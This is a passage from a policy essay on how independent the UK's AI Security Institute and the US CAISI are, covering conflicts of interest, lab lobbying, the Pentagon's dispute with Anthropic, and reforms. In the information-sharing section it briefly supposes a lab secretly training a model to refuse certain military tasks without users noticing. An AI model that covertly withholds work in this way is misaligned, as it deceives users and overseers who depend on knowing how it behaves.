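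Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), he said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the government's account in a letter to Onwurah. Officials had known about Clifford's job at Anthropic since 31 July. In August they agreed that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and didn't use ARIA's information to help it. After he resigned, they let him remain until 6 November under further conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every fortnight. If those conditions were necessary for a two-month transition, the August conditions were probably too weak for a permanent chair.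 McDonald said he was confident in the new arrangements, but also asked officials to look at how the department could handle conflicts of interest better.

Darling (2026) argues in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that the main harm was to British start-ups, which would now have to compete against a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. Clifford took his contacts and knowledge of government with him, and recusal at ARIA did not change that.

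Former lab employees can also inform a government. On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

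Some hiring serves both labs and governments. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs have recruited from US intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA, to protect themselves from foreign spies. Governments also want to keep foreign spies from stealing the labs' models.

### What lobbying might achieve

Labs have been expanding their diplomacy. In August 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, during disputes with the US government over defence and export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Spotlight on Corruption found that businesses already dominate ministers' meetings on data centres.

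Lobbying can make a government's rules stricter as well as more lenient. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) described a race worth billions of pounds to dominate the market. It warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee that wrote the report, feared that some companies' exaggerated predictions of an AI apocalypse would lead ministers to shut down open-source development or exclude smaller firms, as IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported. A large lab can afford to comply with strict safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. A strict rule therefore doesn't prove that a government is independent, and it helps to ask which companies gain from it.

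In June 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, had described the British government's approach as chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The labs' influence over the government could explain this approach, but ministers' sincere belief that light rules bring growth could explain it equally well.

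### How far existing protections help

Competition between labs gives a government some freedom, because a department that falls out with OpenAI can buy a chatbot from Google. Procurement rules are also meant to stop officials from favouring a partner. But AISI can't replace a source of information nearly as easily, since Google can't give it early access to OpenAI's next model.

The neutrality clause in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers only competitions for contracts. The memorandum also says neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurements. Neither clause mentions AISI's findings. DSIT and Google DeepMind could add a sentence saying the partnership will not affect what AISI tests, concludes or publishes. The sentence would not be legally binding, but AISI's director could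 point to it if a minister asked for a less critical report.

Another common protection is to give the jobs to separate teams, so that the people testing a lab's model aren't the ones discussing its data centre. But at the top of the British system, the same people have done both. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while holding a post at AISI, and her work as adviser included economic growth. When she stepped back, Narayan used the Cabinet Office announcement to thank her for building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones. Someone in both jobs can make sure that growth policy takes risks into account, but also knows which investment a critical report might upset.

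Officials can reply that they need to work closely with the labs to understand frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants much tougher rules, partly agrees. It credits AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both. AISI learned more about OpenAI's safeguards from prototypes and weekly meetings than it could have from a customer account. But testers can work closely with engineers without depending on the company's permission. Aircraft inspectors spend years with a manufacturer's staff, and they are harder to intimidate because the law gives them a right to be there.

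### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on a lab. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Negotiations with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude later broke down, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

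Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The sequence of events, from the appeals court's opinion, appears in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.
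- **24 February:** he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- **6 March:** the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

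Besides ending a contract, the designation stopped other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so by refusing the term Anthropic could lose customers who had no part in the dispute.

Both sides had a serious argument. The Pentagon didn't want a software supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic wanted to be free to refuse work it considered dangerous, as other companies do. The Pentagon could have respected both positions by buying from a competitor. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk.

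Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring its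 use in defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open as of 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

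### Sharing information with a customer

In May 2026, two months after the Pentagon called Claude a security risk, CAISI confirmed that its voluntary testing partnership with Anthropic was continuing. The Defense Department belongs to CAISI's taskforce, so a lab in that position has to ask who else in government will see what it gives the testers.

Suppose a lab finds that it can train a model to refuse certain military tasks without users noticing. CAISI would want to know, because a hostile insider might do the same. But Katsas reasoned about what Anthropic might do to Claude's design, so the lab's lawyers would worry about giving the Pentagon evidence for another designation. Although nothing public suggests that the Pentagon used anything Anthropic told CAISI, a cautious lab might still leave such a finding out of its reports.

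Sharing more with government testers could sometimes help a lab, because a clean result might reassure a suspicious customer. The result couldn't settle worries about future changes to the model, but the customer could address those by keeping a fixed version and testing each update before installing it.

The dispute also makes CAISI's findings harder to interpret. If CAISI had published a damning report on Claude in the summer of 2026, readers would have wondered whether it was helping the administration in a feud. They would also have suspected favoritism in a glowing report about a lab on good terms with the White House. An institute needs independence from its own government as much as from the labs, or people won't believe its criticisms even when they are correct.

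Britain is less able than the United States to pressure the labs, because it is a smaller customer and most of the labs are American. But its ministers can bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds under the Procurement Act 2023, so a lab could have similar worries about AISI. AISI and CAISI could reassure labs by promising in their agreements that purchasing officials won't see test information, except when a model already in government use poses an immediate danger.

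### Making the institutes more independent

A publication rule would be the most direct way to stop minor findings from going unpublished. AISI could commit to publishing a summary of every evaluation within a fixed period after a model's release, such as 90 days, and to giving a reason whenever it withheld something. It could also list the labs that had refused access, as MPs asked in 2024. Officials would no longer have to decide each time whether a criticism was worth the trouble, and labs would know the rule before they shared a model. Some labs might share less. Unless the rule were in law, ministers could suspend it as easily as US officials stopped CAISI's publications.

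Giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) its own legal basis would protect it from sudden political changes. AISI describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so ministers can change its name or priorities without asking Parliament. Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah about the institute's name change ten days after announcing it.

The Labour government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* noted press reports that AISI would become an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI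 systems at the point of use.

A statute could give AISI's director a fixed term and the right to publish without a minister's approval, but it would not by itself secure access to models. The promised statute was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so labs could still have refused access. AISI's directors can currently write to the prime minister and get a response the next day, and more distance from ministers could put that access at risk.

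Independent funding would make it harder for ministers to punish AISI by cutting its budget. Ofcom, the communications regulator, charges fees to the companies it oversees, and Parliament could create a similar levy for frontier labs. AISI costs roughly $80 million a year, so a lab with $40 billion in annual sales could pay for the institute with 0.2% of that revenue. The levy would have to be compulsory, because labs could use voluntary contributions to pressure AISI.

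Some of the testing could also move outside government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private evaluators of sensitive systems, and that the UK's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. More testers would make it harder for one lab to influence all of them. But a firm that a lab chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. AISI could avoid this by choosing the evaluator itself and billing the lab.

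Parliament already supervises AISI, though not always easily. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials.

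A public hearing can't cover confidential findings. Parliament could adapt the model of its Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members see secret material from the spy agencies. If a few MPs could read AISI's unpublished evaluations, they could judge whether the published ones were a fair sample. The committee's call for better whistleblower protection could extend to AISI's own staff, who would be the first to know if someone had suppressed a result. The National Audit Office, which audits departments for Parliament and has a legal right to see their documents, could check how long each finding waited for approval and who asked for changes.
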